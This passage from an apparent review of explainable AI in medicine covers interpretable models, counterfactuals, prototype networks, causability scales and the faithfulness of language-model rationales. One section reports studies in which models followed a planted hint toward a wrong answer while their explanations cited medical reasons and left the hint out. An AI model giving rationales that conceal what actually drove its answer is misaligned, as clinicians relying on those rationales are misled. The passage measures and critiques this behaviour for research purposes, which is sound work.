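Readers can also easily mistake the curves for evidence of cause and effect. The pneumonia model predicts a lower risk for patients without a blood urea measurement, presumably because doctors do not order the test for people who look healthy. Skipping the test would not protect anyone. The age curve jumps at 67 and again at 86, and Caruana and colleagues cannot tell whether retirement, different treatment of the very old or chance is responsible. They also warn that adding or removing a feature and retraining would change the other curves, because the features are correlated. An additive model's curves show exactly how it calculates a prediction, but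 not what would happen if a doctor changed one of the patient's values.

### Rudin's case against explaining black boxes

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, argues that high-stakes decisions should use interpretable models instead of black boxes with post hoc explanations. She defines a black box as a model that is secret or too complicated to follow. An explanation that matched the black box in every case could replace it, and any other explanation is wrong in some cases. If a simple model agrees with the black box for 90% of patients, it misdescribes the black box for the other 10%, and the user does not know which patients those are.

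Even when a simple model's outputs agree with those of the model it is meant to explain, it may use different features. Rudin gives the example of journalists who built a simple model of COMPAS that depended on race and concluded that COMPAS did too. But COMPAS may depend on race only through its correlation with age and criminal history.

She adds the practical argument that clinicians often know something that is not in the data, and a readable model lets them see that it is missing and adjust for it. She also argues that complicated models make data entry errors more likely. If a form has 130 values and each has a 1% chance of being entered wrong, about 73% of forms will contain at least one error.

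Rudin disputes the common view that a model must give up accuracy to be readable, at least for structured data with meaningful features, such as laboratory values and diagnoses. Many different models often fit a limited dataset about equally well. Rudin calls the set of all models with close to the best accuracy the Rashomon set, and argues that if it is large and varied, it probably includes one that a person can read. This does not guarantee a readable model for any particular dataset, and finding one can take a lot of computation and expert time. She also writes that she has never encountered a high-stakes problem that needed a black box, though this is evidence from one researcher's projects.

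Readability can even improve accuracy. When Rudin's team predicted failures in New York's electrical grid, the choice of algorithm changed performance by at most 1%, while reading the results and correcting the data improved it much more.

She proposes that regulators ban black boxes for certain high-stakes decisions if an interpretable model performs equally well. Her weaker proposal would only require companies to report the accuracy of interpretable alternatives. Hospitals would then have accuracy figures for alternatives to the specific product they are considering, which general comparisons cannot provide.

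### Accuracy on patient records

The pneumonia study included a second task, predicting which patients would return to hospital within 30 days. Caruana and colleagues report these AUCs:

| Model | Death from pneumonia | Readmission |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.843 | 0.752 |
| Additive model | 0.854 | 0.780 |
| Additive model with pairs | 0.858 | 0.783 |
| Random forest | 0.846 | 0.767 |
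| Boosted trees | 0.849 | 0.784 |

The additive model with pairs performed best on the first task and almost matched the best model on the second. But the readmission model has 4,456 terms, which is too many curves for anyone to study, so the researchers sorted the terms for each patient and displayed the six that raised the risk most. A doctor can check this list exactly, but can't realistically search the whole model for another problem like the asthma one.

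Larger comparisons also find small differences on average. *Challenging the Performance-Interpretability Trade-off* (Kruschel, Hambauer and colleagues, 2024) compared seven kinds of additive model with seven common machine-learning models on 20 datasets and found no strict trade-off between performance and interpretability. *Comparison of generalised additive models and neural networks in applications* (Doohan, Kook and Burke, 2025) reviewed 143 papers covering 430 datasets and found that neither type of model was consistently better. Neural networks tended to outperform additive models when there were more data and more features, although their lead shrank over the years.

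On tables, readable models face stronger competition from boosted trees than from neural networks. *Enhancing AI Interpretability with Localised Architectures* (2026) notes that boosted trees generally outperform neural networks there, and that additive models lose accuracy when the outcome depends mainly on combinations of many features. In *TabArena*, Erickson, Purucker and colleagues (2025) tested 16 models on 51 datasets and generally got the best results by combining many tuned versions of a model, which makes it harder to read. Foundation models, large networks that developers train in advance on many other tables, did best on small datasets. This matters for medicine because Doohan and colleagues found additive models competitive on small datasets. The field is still moving quickly. In *TabAbax* (2026), which ranks 99 methods on 51 datasets, the top entry won about 95% of its comparisons.

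Such rankings can exaggerate how much worse readable models perform, since a model can rank higher by a margin too small to matter to a patient. TabArena also leaves out data that change over time, as hospital data often do.

The choice of readable model also matters. On one dataset in *XNNTab* (2025), logistic regression had an F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1, of 0.70, and boosted trees had 0.72. On another, logistic regression scored only 0.36 and boosted trees 0.97, but a single decision tree reached 0.93. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (Billa, Orlandi and colleagues, 2026) compared 16 interpretable methods on 216 datasets. Additive models built from boosted trees and a method that searches for short equations did best at predicting a quantity. No method was reliably ahead at sorting cases into two classes, as in most diagnosis. A developer who tries only one readable model may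 therefore wrongly conclude that a black box is necessary.

### Concept bottleneck models

Individual pixels have no medical meaning, so a concept bottleneck model first predicts named clinical findings from the image and then predicts the diagnosis from those findings alone.

Take a hypothetical model for arthritis of the knee. A neural network reads the X-ray and gives a score of 0.9 for bone spurs and 0.8 for a narrowed joint space. The second step is a logistic regression:

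log(p / (1 − p)) = −3 + 2 × spurs + 3 × narrowing

Suppose a network scores findings such as bone spurs, and a second step combines the scores into log odds of 1.2, which is a 77% probability of arthritis. A radiologist who sees no spurs can set the spur score to zero, which lowers the probability to 35%. A saliency map does not allow this kind of correction. However, only the second step is readable, and the network that finds the spurs is as opaque as any other.

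The scores can also encode information other than the concepts they are named after, a problem called concept leakage. Suppose some of the training images come from a specialist clinic where arthritis is more common. If developers train both steps together, the network may learn to give spurs a score of 0.95 on images from that clinic and 0.85 on similar images from elsewhere. A radiologist would take both scores to mean that spurs are present, but the higher score adds 0.2 more to the log odds than the lower one. The diagnosis then depends partly on the clinic, but that part appears on the display as the effect of bone spurs.

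Developers can reduce leakage by training the steps separately or by passing on only a yes or no for each finding. A yes or no omits the network's uncertainty about borderline findings, which may reduce accuracy. An incomplete list of findings may also reduce accuracy, because the second step has no other access to the image.

Doctors also have to label every finding in the training images, which is expensive. Developers can avoid this by using a medical foundation model trained on images together with their written reports. The model can score how well an image matches a phrase such as "bone spurs", and developers can use that score as the concept. Because the concept's name is then only a label for a similarity score, the score needs testing against doctors' own readings before a clinician relies on it.

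Other models combine findings a doctor can recognize with a neural network's output. In *Self-eXplainable AI for Medical Image Analysis*, a survey of more than 200 papers, Hou, Liu and colleagues (2024) describe OvcaFinder, which diagnoses ovarian cancer. It uses routine clinical variables, a radiologist's rating of the ultrasound image and a neural network's prediction, also from ultrasound. The network's prediction still comes from a black box. Hou and colleagues observe that most studies of such combinations focus on improving accuracy and analyse the explanations only briefly.

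### Prototype networks

A prototype network compares parts of a new image with parts of training images that it has selected as typical of each class. For a bird, these might be the head and the feathers of a blue jay. The score for a class is

score = w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + … + wₘsₘ

where each s is the similarity between a prototype and the part of the new image that matches it best, and each w is a learned weight. The user sees the matching parts side by side. On a mammogram, the network could compare the edge of a lump with the edge of a known cancer. Unlike a heat map that software adds afterwards, these comparisons are steps in the network's own calculation.

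However, the network measures similarity between its internal numbers, which may not correspond to what a radiologist sees. Two patches of lung may match because both contain the same sign of infection or because the same type of scanner produced both images, and the display looks the same in either case. Rudin cites a chest X-ray network that picked up on the word "portable" printed on the image, which identified the equipment. A prototype taken from that part of the image would expose the problem at once, though she accepts that a post hoc explanation would have done so too. If the network instead recognized the portable machine from the contrast of the lungs, the prototype would show lung tissue and look medically reasonable.

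Rudin reports that prototype networks have been about as accurate as the black-box networks they were based on, although they are harder to train. Her example is a bird classifier. Its success is weak evidence that the method would lose no accuracy in mammography, because bird species have fixed markings that experts can point to, whereas early cancers vary and can be hard for even a radiologist to see.

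## Counterfactual, case-based and written explanations

Feature scores divide a patient's prediction among the inputs. A counterfactual explanation describes the smallest change in the inputs that would have changed the output. Case-based explanations show similar past cases, and written explanations give reasons in ordinary language. Doctors explain their own decisions in much the same ways, so these explanations are easy to follow, but they may not accurately describe how the model reached its output.

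### How to find a counterfactual

Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, gave counterfactual explanations a fixed form. Each explanation states that the model returned a certain score because some variables had certain values, and that it would have returned another score if those values had been different and all the others the same. The reader can follow this without understanding the model.

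Finding the different values is like training in reverse. Training holds the data fixed and adjusts the model's weights, whereas this search holds the weights fixed and adjusts the patient's data to minimize

λ × [ f(x′) − y′ ]² + d(x, x′)

Here x is the patient's data, x′ is the altered version, f is the model and y′ is the desired output, such as a risk just under a treatment threshold. The first term is large if the output misses the target. The second is the distance between the altered data and the patient's real data. The algorithm raises λ until the output is close enough to the target. Starting the search from several random points can produce several counterfactuals. Wachter and colleagues suggest offering more than one, because a single counterfactual may involve something the person cannot change.

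They measure distance as

d(x, x′) = Σ |xₖ − x′ₖ| / MADₖ

MADₖ is the median absolute deviation of feature k, which is how far a typical patient is from the median. If MADₖ is 10 years for age and 0.5 mmol/L for lactate, a 20-year change in age counts as much as a 1 mmol/L change in lactate. Adding up absolute differences also tends to leave most features unchanged, which keeps the explanation short.

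The choice of distance measure can make a counterfactual absurd. When the team explained predicted grades for law students using unscaled squared differences, some counterfactuals contained earlier grade averages of −1.6 and 8.4. With the scaled distance, the earlier grades did not change. For two Black students, the counterfactual changed their race as well as their test score, which showed that the model depended on race. A counterfactual that leaves race unchanged is not evidence that the model ignores it.

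The team's medical example was a small neural network that predicts diabetes risk from eight variables. One woman's score would have been 0.51 if her two-hour serum insulin had been 154.3. A doctor can compare that insulin level with her laboratory report, but the woman cannot change her insulin level directly.

### What a normal lactate would change

In the invented example, the model predicts a 55% risk of death for a patient with low oxygen, high lactate and age over 75. Suppose the hospital treats patients whose predicted risk is 30% or more.

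| Finding changed | Predicted risk | Fall in percentage points | Below the threshold? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lactate normal | 25% | 30 | Yes |
| Oxygen normal | 25% | 30 | Yes |
| Age 75 or under | 50% | 5 | No |
| Lactate and oxygen normal | 15% | 40 | Yes |

A normal lactate alone would bring the patient below the threshold, and so would normal oxygen alone. Correcting lactate lowers the predicted risk by 30 points, although the Shapley value of high lactate was 20. The Shapley value averages over orders in which lactate adds 10 points and orders in which it adds 30. The counterfactual starts from the actual patient, who also has low oxygen, so only the 30 applies. Correcting both findings lowers the predicted risk by 40 points, not the 60 obtained by adding their separate effects.

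Counterfactuals can also distinguish two models that have the same Shapley values. In the second invented model, each finding adds a fixed amount, so a normal lactate would lower the risk only to 35%. That is still above the threshold, so the counterfactual would have to change both lactate and oxygen.

However, neither the 20 nor the 30 means that lowering lactate would save the patient. The 25% is the model's prediction for someone over 75 with low oxygen and normal lactate. Lactate often rises because the tissues are short of oxygen, for example in shock. A treatment that removed lactate from the blood without treating the shock would change the model's input but might leave the patient's actual risk unchanged.

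In symbols, the model estimates

P(death | low oxygen, over 75, lactate normal)

while the doctor needs

P(death | low oxygen, over 75, do(lactate normal))

The word "do" means that someone intervenes to set the value instead of only observing it. Calculating the second quantity would require a causal model that specifies whether lactate itself contributes to death or only indicates something that does. The model would also need to include other causes of both high lactate and death, such as a severe infection, and the other effects of the treatment. If low oxygen caused the high lactate, correcting the oxygen would eventually change both inputs, and the prediction would fall to 15% instead of 25%. Even then, the predicted 15% describes patients who arrived with normal values, and showing that treated patients do equally well would require a trial or strong assumptions.

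Wachter and colleagues deliberately leave out a causal model. One purpose of their method is to help people find errors in their data, which doesn't require one. If a nurse had typed in the wrong lactate value, for example, the doctor would want to know what the model predicts with the correct value and everything else unchanged. Wachter and colleagues accept that an accurate causal model may help medical professionals choose an intervention.

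Clinical counterfactuals also need limits on which changes the algorithm may make. According to *Ethical Considerations on Artificial Intelligence, Health and Health Care*, counterfactuals should be physiologically plausible and preserve legitimate correlations between features. Without such limits, an algorithm could lower the patient's age, or change one blood value but not another that always moves with it.

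### Counterfactual images

If the same search adjusts the pixels of an image, it usually finds a change that nobody can see, because tiny alterations to many pixels can be enough to change a classifier's output. A doctor learns nothing from the altered image. Researchers therefore use generative models, which learn to produce realistic images, to look for visible changes that alter the output.

In Google Research's *Using generative AI to investigate medical imagery models and datasets*, the researchers train a classifier, freeze it, then train an image generator, StylEx, and use it to show separate visual attributes that influence the classifier. Experts from several disciplines, including social scientists, review each attribute. The researchers apply the method to classifiers of eye photographs and chest X-rays, including one that predicts a patient's race from an X-ray.

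In *Dissection of medical AI reasoning processes via physician and generative-AI collaboration*, DeGrave, Cai and colleagues used counterfactual images to audit classifiers that distinguish melanoma from similar-looking skin lesions. According to Stanford HAI, they audited five classifiers, some from academic research and others available to consumers. A generative model altered each image to change the classifier's prediction, and dermatologists described the differences. The journal version, *Auditing the inference processes of medical-image classifiers by leveraging generative AI* (2023), reports that the classifiers relied on pigmentation patterns within the lesion, as dermatologists do. They also relied on the texture of the surrounding skin and the colour balance of the image, which can depend on the camera and lighting.

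A saliency map could not easily have shown the effect of colour balance, because colour balance affects the whole picture. Mertes, Huber and colleagues (2022), in *GANterfactual*, make the related point that the relevant information in medical images often consists of texture and structure. A pair of images can directly show differences in colour balance, texture or structure.

A weakness of this method is that the generator may change features that the classifier does not use. If melanomas in the training images tend to be both darker and larger, the generator may alter colour and size together even though only colour affects the classifier's output. The doctor would then describe both changes, and researchers would have to vary colour and size separately to find out which one matters.

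In *Development and validation of an AI algorithm*, a study of retinal images, eye specialists could hardly distinguish the generated images from real ones. The study suggests that such images could show patients with diabetes the consequences of good or poor blood sugar control. But an image generated to change a classifier's answer shows what the classifier associates with a healthy or diseased eye. However realistic it looks, it does not forecast what will happen to a patient's eye, for the same reason that the lactate counterfactual does not predict the effect of treatment.

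*Counterfactual Diffusion Models Provide Interpretable Explanations of Artificial Intelligence Models in Pathology* altered tumour images to raise or lower a classifier's predicted probability of microsatellite instability, a genetic feature of some cancers, and then tested the images on other classifiers. Predictions from classifiers built on three separate foundation models shifted in the intended direction, which suggests that the changes have a meaning beyond one network. However, this test could easily miss a flaw peculiar to the original classifier, because other classifiers might not respond to it.

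### Similar past cases

Example-based methods explain a prediction by showing a similar case from the training data, according to *MiMICRI*, a paper on heart images. A common way to find similar cases is to compare the lists of numbers that a network computes for images just before its final layer. Software stores the list for every training image, measures how far each is from the new image's list, and shows the closest cases with their confirmed diagnoses.

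Suppose a network classifies a lung nodule as malignant, and the display shows the five closest nodules in the training data, four of which were malignant at biopsy. A radiologist can check whether these resemble the new nodule in size and outline, and whether any of the diagnoses looks wrong. If all five images come from one scanner or from much younger patients, the radiologist has a reason to doubt the prediction. The software should display each one's distance from the new nodule, because it will always find a nearest case, even for a patient unlike anyone in the training data.

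If four of the five cases shown are cancers, that does not mean the patient has an 80% risk. Five cases are too few for an estimate, and developers often include a higher proportion of cancers in the training data than a clinic would see.

The cases may also differ from the new image in the feature that decided the prediction. The distance weights all the numbers in the list equally, but the final layer may give one of them a very large weight. Two images can then be close overall but get opposite predictions. Prototype networks avoid this problem because they base their predictions on the comparisons themselves.

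A training case that resembles the current patient may have had little influence on the model. To measure that influence, developers have to estimate how the model would change if they removed the case from the training data.

### Written rationales

A language model produces text in small pieces, each depending on everything before it. Step-by-step reasoning that the model writes before its answer can therefore affect the answer, but reasons it writes afterwards cannot. Even reasoning that comes first may have little effect, because the model still has the whole question as input and may produce the same answer without the reasoning.

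Reading a rationale carefully does not reveal whether it is faithful. *A rubric landscape for evaluating clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) points out that a rationale can be complete and correct without having caused the answer, so a checklist cannot measure faithfulness. Researchers have to change something and observe what happens. They have four main ways to do this:

- Remove a fact that the rationale cites, and see whether the answer changes.
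- Alter a fact, and see whether the answer and the stated reasoning change with it.
- Add a misleading hint, and see whether the rationale mentions it.
- Damage the written reasoning, let the model continue from there, and see whether the answer changes.

In *Walk the Talk?*, Matton, Ness and colleagues (2025) removed facts from 30 patient cases in MedQA, a set of questions from medical licensing exams. They collected 50 responses to each version of a question because a model's answers vary. For every fact, they measured how much removing it changed the distribution of answers and how often the explanations cited it. Their faithfulness score is the correlation between the two, so a model scores 1 if it cites facts exactly in proportion to their effect. GPT-3.5 scored 0.50, GPT-4o 0.34 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 0.30. The intervals are wide (0.01 to 0.59 for Claude) and overlap, so the ranking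 is uncertain.

One case describes a 19-year-old woman with anorexia who collapsed during cheerleading practice, and asks for the best long-term treatment. These are the results for Claude 3.5 Sonnet:

| Fact in the case | Effect on the answers (0 = none) | Explanations citing it |
|---|---|---|
| Mental status on arrival (alert and oriented) | 0.32 | 0% |
| Vital signs on arrival | 0.07 | 100% |
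| Refusal of further treatment | 0.10 | 96% |

A doctor who read these explanations would probably check the vital signs and never learn that the woman's mental status had affected the answers more.

*Faithful or Just Plausible?* (Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues, 2026) tested ChatGPT-5, Claude 4.1 Opus and Gemini 2.5 Pro on 100 MedQA questions, requiring them to support each step of their reasoning with an exact quotation from the question. Blacking out one quoted passage at a time changed the answer in only about 10% of cases.

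This figure exaggerates the problem because exam cases often contain several clues to the same answer. Suppose the treatment threshold in the invented example were 20%. Correcting only the lactate or only the oxygen would leave the predicted risk at 25%, so removing one finding at a time would make both seem irrelevant. Correcting both would lower the risk to 15% and change the decision. Afolabi and colleagues acknowledge that single removals give a lower bound on the influence of the cited facts.

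Removing steps slightly lowered overall accuracy for all three models. They also report that it helped the models more often than it harmed them, but this is misleading because they compare the share of wrong answers that were corrected with the share of right answers that became wrong, and the models had first answered many more questions right than wrong.

Their test with hints is more convincing because the hints clearly changed many answers. The researchers added a sentence stating that a particular wrong option was correct. Claude then chose that option in 80% of cases, ChatGPT in 74% and Gemini in 85%. Claude's explanations mentioned the hint about half the time, while those of the other two almost never did. The explanations that left it out gave medical reasons instead. A doctor who types a suspected diagnosis into the question may supply a similar hint, although the study tested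 only explicit ones. Developers have since released newer versions of all three systems, so the exact rates may have changed.

*Right Diagnoses, Decorative Reasoning* (Xu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) altered facts instead of removing them. In one question, an edit changed "acute mountain sickness" to "chronic mountain sickness". Llama-3.1-8B still wrote about the acute form and recommended the same drug. Across 11 open models, including Qwen2.5, Gemma 2 and several medical models, 72.9% of such edits changed neither the answer nor the relevant part of the reasoning.

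Two clinicians checked 197 of the edited questions and judged that the original answer was still defensible in 98.5% of them, so an unchanged answer was usually acceptable. The evidence of a problem is that the written reasoning mentioned the new fact in only 10.5% of cases. Some of these omissions may be harmless, since a doctor would not discuss a changed age that does not affect treatment. But when the researchers damaged the written reasoning, accuracy stayed about the same, which suggests that the answers did not depend much on it. The open models are small by current standards. The 72.9% does not cover GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, because the researchers kept only the answers from those models.

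Xu and colleagues call reasoning that did not produce the answer "decorative", which they distinguish from "misleading". Such reasoning can still list the relevant facts and help a doctor check the answer.

In *Right Answer, Wrong Reason*, Bolla, Purkayastha and Nandi (2026) found a similar pattern in six models, including GPT-4o-mini, MedGemma and a version of DeepSeek-R1. Removing a cited concept changed the answer 23.3% of the time. The rate was lower for correct answers (21%) than for wrong ones (40%), which they attribute to shortcuts. Redundant clues could produce the same difference, because removing one of several clues that support an answer should not change it. This is a small preprint with some inconsistent figures, so it adds only modest support.

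### Turning scores into text

Language models can also write up the results of another explanation method. *From Explainability to Action* (Kandala, Moharir and Nayak, 2025) argues that a SHAP plot in a 15-minute psychiatric consultation is just more data to interpret. It proposes giving a language model the SHAP scores, the patient's history and passages from clinical guidelines, so that it can write a short summary. The paper describes an existing system that uses boosted trees to predict suicide risk from clinical notes, calculates SHAP scores and has a language model turn them into a narrative that follows a standard suicide-risk assessment.

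Such a summary can be unfaithful because the scores may misrepresent the prediction model or the text may misrepresent the scores. Kandala and colleagues call hallucination, the invention of false content, a serious risk of this approach. Guidelines do not remove the risk, because they contain medical reasons that the prediction model may never have used.

In the invented example, the Shapley values were 20 points for low oxygen, 20 for high lactate and 5 for age. A language model might write, "Poor oxygenation has raised this patient's lactate. Correcting the oxygen would reduce the risk of death by 20 points." The first sentence is medically plausible, but the scores don't support it. The second treats a share of a prediction as the effect of a treatment, and even the risk model's prediction would fall by 30 points, not 20, if the oxygen value were corrected. The language model could also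 reverse a sign and describe a finding that lowered the predicted risk as one that raised it.

A fixed template avoids most of these errors, with a sentence such as "Compared with a patient who has none of the three findings, high lactate accounts for 20 of the 45 additional percentage points." This is less fluent, but software can fill in the numbers without adding a medical claim. If a hospital prefers free text, it can display the original scores beside the text and automatically check every number, direction and named finding against them. A causal claim such as the one about oxygen is harder to catch automatically, because every finding and number in it may be correct.

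## Explainability and causability

A doctor can read an accurate summary of a model's SHAP scores and still form a wrong idea of what is happening to the patient. In *Causability and explainability of artificial intelligence in medicine*, Holzinger, Langs and colleagues (2019) therefore distinguish explainability, which concerns what a system shows, from causability, which concerns what a person understands.

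They define explainability as highlighting the parts of the data and model that contributed to the model's accuracy on its training data or to a particular prediction. Causability, in their definition, is the extent to which an explanation gives a human expert a specified level of causal understanding "with effectiveness, efficiency and satisfaction" in a given situation.

This definition is modeled on usability, which the standard ISO 9241-11 measures by the same three attributes, according to *Usability of an App for Medical History Taking in General Practice*. For explanations, Holzinger and colleagues take effectiveness to mean an adequate level of detail, efficiency a minimum of time and effort, and satisfaction how well the explanation served the decision. A claim about causability therefore has to specify the expert and the task. "Grad-CAM has high causability" is incomplete because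 it specifies neither. Researchers could test a claim such as "this display lets liver specialists identify the decisive findings within two minutes."

Later descriptions of causability are less consistent. Holzinger and colleagues call it a property of a person, although they define it as a measure of an explanation. Plass, Kargl and colleagues (2023), in *Explainability and causability in digital pathology*, use it to measure explanation interfaces, the screens through which a user receives and questions explanations. In practice, causability describes how well a particular explanation works for a particular person.

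Holzinger, Carrington and Müller (2019), in *Measuring the Quality of Explanations*, express the gap between machine and expert in a formula that applies to both:

s = f(r, k, c)

Here s is a statement such as a diagnosis, r is the available representation of the facts, k is prior knowledge and c is the context. A network and a pathologist may work from the same slide, but the network's knowledge is in its algorithm, while the pathologist's includes training and experience that are hard to put into words. An explanation of the network's output describes the network's r and k, and the pathologist has to relate these to her own.

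### A pathologist's account of a liver biopsy

Holzinger, Langs and colleagues asked an experienced pathologist to explain a diagnosis of steatohepatitis (an inflamed fatty liver) with mild scarring. The tissue looked like alcohol-related liver disease, and the diagnosis ended with a question about the patient's drinking. The pathologist listed about a dozen findings. The researchers did not run a neural network on this slide, so the last column below is an inference from how saliency maps work.

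| Finding | Kind of information | On a heat map |
|---|---|---|
| Ten portal fields (areas with blood vessels and bile ducts) can be assessed | Whether the sample is large enough | Absent |
| The lobules have kept their normal structure | A normal finding | No particular spot to highlight |
| Fat affects about 30% of the tissue | An amount | Possibly bright areas, but no percentage |
| Swollen cells in the centre of the lobules contain Mallory-Denk bodies (clumps of protein) | A named abnormality and its location | Possibly a bright region, but no name |
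| Neutrophils, a type of white blood cell, surround most of the swollen cells | A relation between two findings | Possibly the same bright region |
| An iron stain shows minor deposits | Evidence from another stain | Absent unless the network received that stain |

The pathologist also described the general procedure for reading a liver slide. It starts with the sample and staining quality, moves to overall structure at low magnification, and then covers portal fields, bile ducts, cells and scarring at higher magnification. Each feature has a list of possible values. The procedure shows what the pathologist looked for and did not find, such as cirrhosis or a tumour. A heat map for steatohepatitis does not show why the network rejected other diagnoses.

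The case is better evidence about missing findings than about missing causes, because neither of the pathologist's accounts states how the findings lead to the diagnosis. Holzinger and colleagues write that the findings contribute with different weights and causal relations. They also acknowledge that experts sometimes cannot explain their own decisions.

### Three meanings of cause

Heavy drinking can cause steatohepatitis, which makes liver cells swell. If a network detects the swelling and raises its score for the disease, the swelling is a cause of the network's output but an effect of the patient's disease. Both causal relations are distinct from what the pathologist believes about them.

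Researchers need different evidence for each.

- **The cause of the output:** they can cover or alter the swollen cells and see whether the score changes. Innani and colleagues call this causal validity.
- **The cause of the disease:** they need evidence about patients. Mattioli and Pelillo (2026), in *Scientific Explanations in Health Sciences*, discuss the view of the philosophers Federica Russo and Jon Williamson that a causal claim in medicine requires both a plausible mechanism and a statistical dependence.
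- **A person's understanding:** they have to test the person, for example by asking which changes to the slide would alter the score.

Someone can be right about one of these and wrong about another. A doctor could see exactly how asthma lowered the predicted risk in the pneumonia model and wrongly conclude that asthma protects patients. A pathologist may know that alcohol damages the liver but not realize that a network has responded to the stain colour of a clinic with many heavy drinkers.

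The definition of causability does not specify which kind of cause the expert should understand. Holzinger and colleagues give examples of causal questions, mostly about the patient. These follow the computer scientist Judea Pearl's three levels: what a feature on the slide indicates about the disease (association), whether a treatment would cure the patient (intervention), and whether it was the treatment that cured the patient (counterfactual). Their definition of explainability, however, concerns only the model.

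Innani and colleagues judge causability by whether an explanation agrees with established pathology, so a faithful explanation of a bad model gets a low rating. For example, a map that highlights the edge of the slide rates badly compared with one that highlights sieve-like glands in high-grade prostate cancer. But if the network relies on the edge, the edge map is more useful because it exposes a fault.

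### The System Causability Scale

To measure causability, Holzinger, Carrington and Müller adapted the System Usability Scale, a ten-item questionnaire from 1986. Their System Causability Scale also has ten statements, which a user rates from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). The score is the sum of the ratings divided by 50.

They illustrated it with one physician's ratings of the Framingham Risk Tool, which estimates the ten-year risk of coronary artery disease from sex, age, smoking, blood pressure, two cholesterol values and treatment for high blood pressure. The table shows that physician's ratings next to those of an invented pathologist who has used a heat map.

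| Statement, shortened | Framingham physician | Invented pathologist |
|---|---|---|
| 1. The data included all known relevant causal factors | 3 | 2 |
| 2. I understood the explanations in the context of my work | 5 | 4 |
| 3. I could change the level of detail | 5 | 3 |
| 4. I needed no support to understand them | 5 | 4 |
| 5. They helped me understand causality | 5 | 2 |
| 6. I could use them with my own knowledge | 3 | 4 |
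| 7. I found no inconsistencies between them | 5 | 4 |
| 8. Most people would quickly learn to understand them | 3 | 4 |
| 9. I needed no further references, such as guidelines | 4 | 3 |
| 10. I received them promptly and efficiently | 5 | 5 |
| Sum | 43 | 35 |
| Score | 0.86 | 0.70 |

The hypothetical pathologist disagrees with both statements about causes (items 1 and 5) but still gives a score of 0.70. Someone who strongly disagreed with those two and strongly agreed with the other eight would give 0.84, almost the same as the Framingham physician's score. The total therefore mainly measures how clear and convenient an explanation seems.

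The scores are also easy to misread. The lowest possible score is 0.2, since ten ratings of 1 add up to 10 out of a possible 50, and a neutral answer to every item gives 0.6. *APOLLO* (2024), which used the scale for warnings about phishing emails, incorrectly gives the scale's range as 0 to 1. All ten statements are favourable, so a person who tends to agree with questionnaire statements will score any explanation highly. The usability scale reduces this problem by alternating favourable and unfavourable statements.

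Holzinger and colleagues also acknowledge that the ratings are ranks, so the step from 1 to 2 may not represent the same difference in opinion as the step from 4 to 5. Adding up the ratings treats these steps as equal.

### Later studies with the scale

Alabi, Almangush and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring the Usability and Quality of Explanations*, applied the scale to their own web tool, a neural network that predicts whether early tongue cancer will return. Of the 16 people they invited, 11 responded: five cancer researchers, three machine-learning researchers, one pathologist, one radiologist and one surgeon. The mean score was 0.74, which they took as a sign of good explanations. They proposed revising a tool that scores between 0.5 and 0.7, and both retraining and rebuilding one that scores below 0.5. No comparison with users' actual understanding supports these cut-offs.

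A larger study gives reason to doubt that 0.74 means much. In *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration*, Furby, Cunnington and colleagues (2025) had 104 lay people play blackjack with advice from a neural network. One group saw an accurate model's recommended moves without any explanation, and its score was also 0.74. The highest score, 0.78, came from the group that saw the accurate model's concepts as well. Furby and colleagues suggest that the scores may be so similar because each participant saw only one version and had nothing to compare it with.

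In the same paper, 12 doctors and trainees with expertise in dermatology used a concept bottleneck model for skin lesions. They gave it a causability score of 0.68, and their average answer on whether the explanations helped them understand causality was exactly neutral. Furby and colleagues call 0.68 an average result, but that benchmark comes from the usability scale, where 68 out of 100 is average. It does not apply to the causability scale, which has different statements and scoring.

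Attanasio and Mortezapour (2025), in *Quality of explanation of xAI from the prespective of Italian end-users*, carried out a partial validation. After translating the scale into Italian and back, they asked 15 experts whether each item was necessary and calculated

CVR = (nₑ − N/2) / (N/2)

where N is the number of experts and nₑ is the number who answered "necessary". The content validity ratio (CVR) is 1 if everyone considers an item necessary and 0 if half do. Item 8, about how quickly most people would learn, scored 0.08 and fell below the minimum of 0.49, so they removed it. Five students then answered the remaining nine items while thinking aloud. Attanasio and Mortezapour did not test whether people give similar answers on different occasions, and they recommend caution until someone does. Their procedure also cannot show whether people with high scores understand a model better than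 people with low scores.

Some studies use only part of the scale. *EviGen* (2026), which evaluates written rationales, gave clinical reviewers five statements under the scale's name, none of which mentions causes. *Moral Decision Making in Human-Agent Teams* used all ten statements, but as a starting point for detailed interviews. This is probably the better use of the scale with small groups, because an interviewer can ask what a person understood and compare it with what the system did.

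### Why a high rating can mislead

A user can rate how clear an explanation is, but usually cannot tell whether it is faithful. Suppose a network has classified the liver biopsy by its stain colour, and two displays explain the result. One correctly identifies the colour, while the other highlights the swollen cells, which the network ignored. The pathologist would probably rate the second display higher for fitting her knowledge and helping her understand causality, although it would worsen her understanding of the network.

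Alabi and colleagues made this mistake when they took agreement with item 7, the absence of inconsistencies, as a measure of soundness, and item 3, control over the level of detail, as a measure of completeness. They treated both as components of fidelity, or faithfulness. Answers to a questionnaire cannot establish either, since a false explanation can be consistent. In interviews for *The Role of Explanations in AI-Generated Alerts*, a senior neonatal doctor preferred one method because it fitted with "my ground truth". That kind of fit raises an explanation's ratings whether or not the model worked that way.

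Mattioli and Pelillo warn that plausible but unfaithful explanations can produce misplaced confidence, and they criticize evaluations that equate trust with satisfaction. This criticism applies more to the scale than to the definition of causability, which requires effectiveness as well as satisfaction. Holzinger, Carrington and Müller themselves say the scale measures the user's perception.

A better evaluation would test faithfulness on the model and understanding on the user. *Evaluating Explainability*, a framework from staff of the US Food and Drug Administration, assesses consistency, plausibility, fidelity and usefulness separately. Studies still often measure understanding by self-report. *A Systematic Review of User-Centred Evaluation of Explainable AI in Healthcare* lists one study that asked participants whether they understood how the model would behave for another patient. Researchers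 could instead show participants another patient, ask them to predict the model's output and check the answer.

The missing causal model is a harder problem. Holzinger, Langs and colleagues acknowledge that measuring the causability of a machine's explanation requires the explanation to be based on a causal model, which most machine-learning algorithms lack, or to be mapped to the expert's own model. An ordinary network learns which patterns accompany a disease. A pathologist can find out what causes the network's output, but even the best display cannot show her what causes the disease unless someone adds that knowledge.

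### What-if questions and clinical concepts

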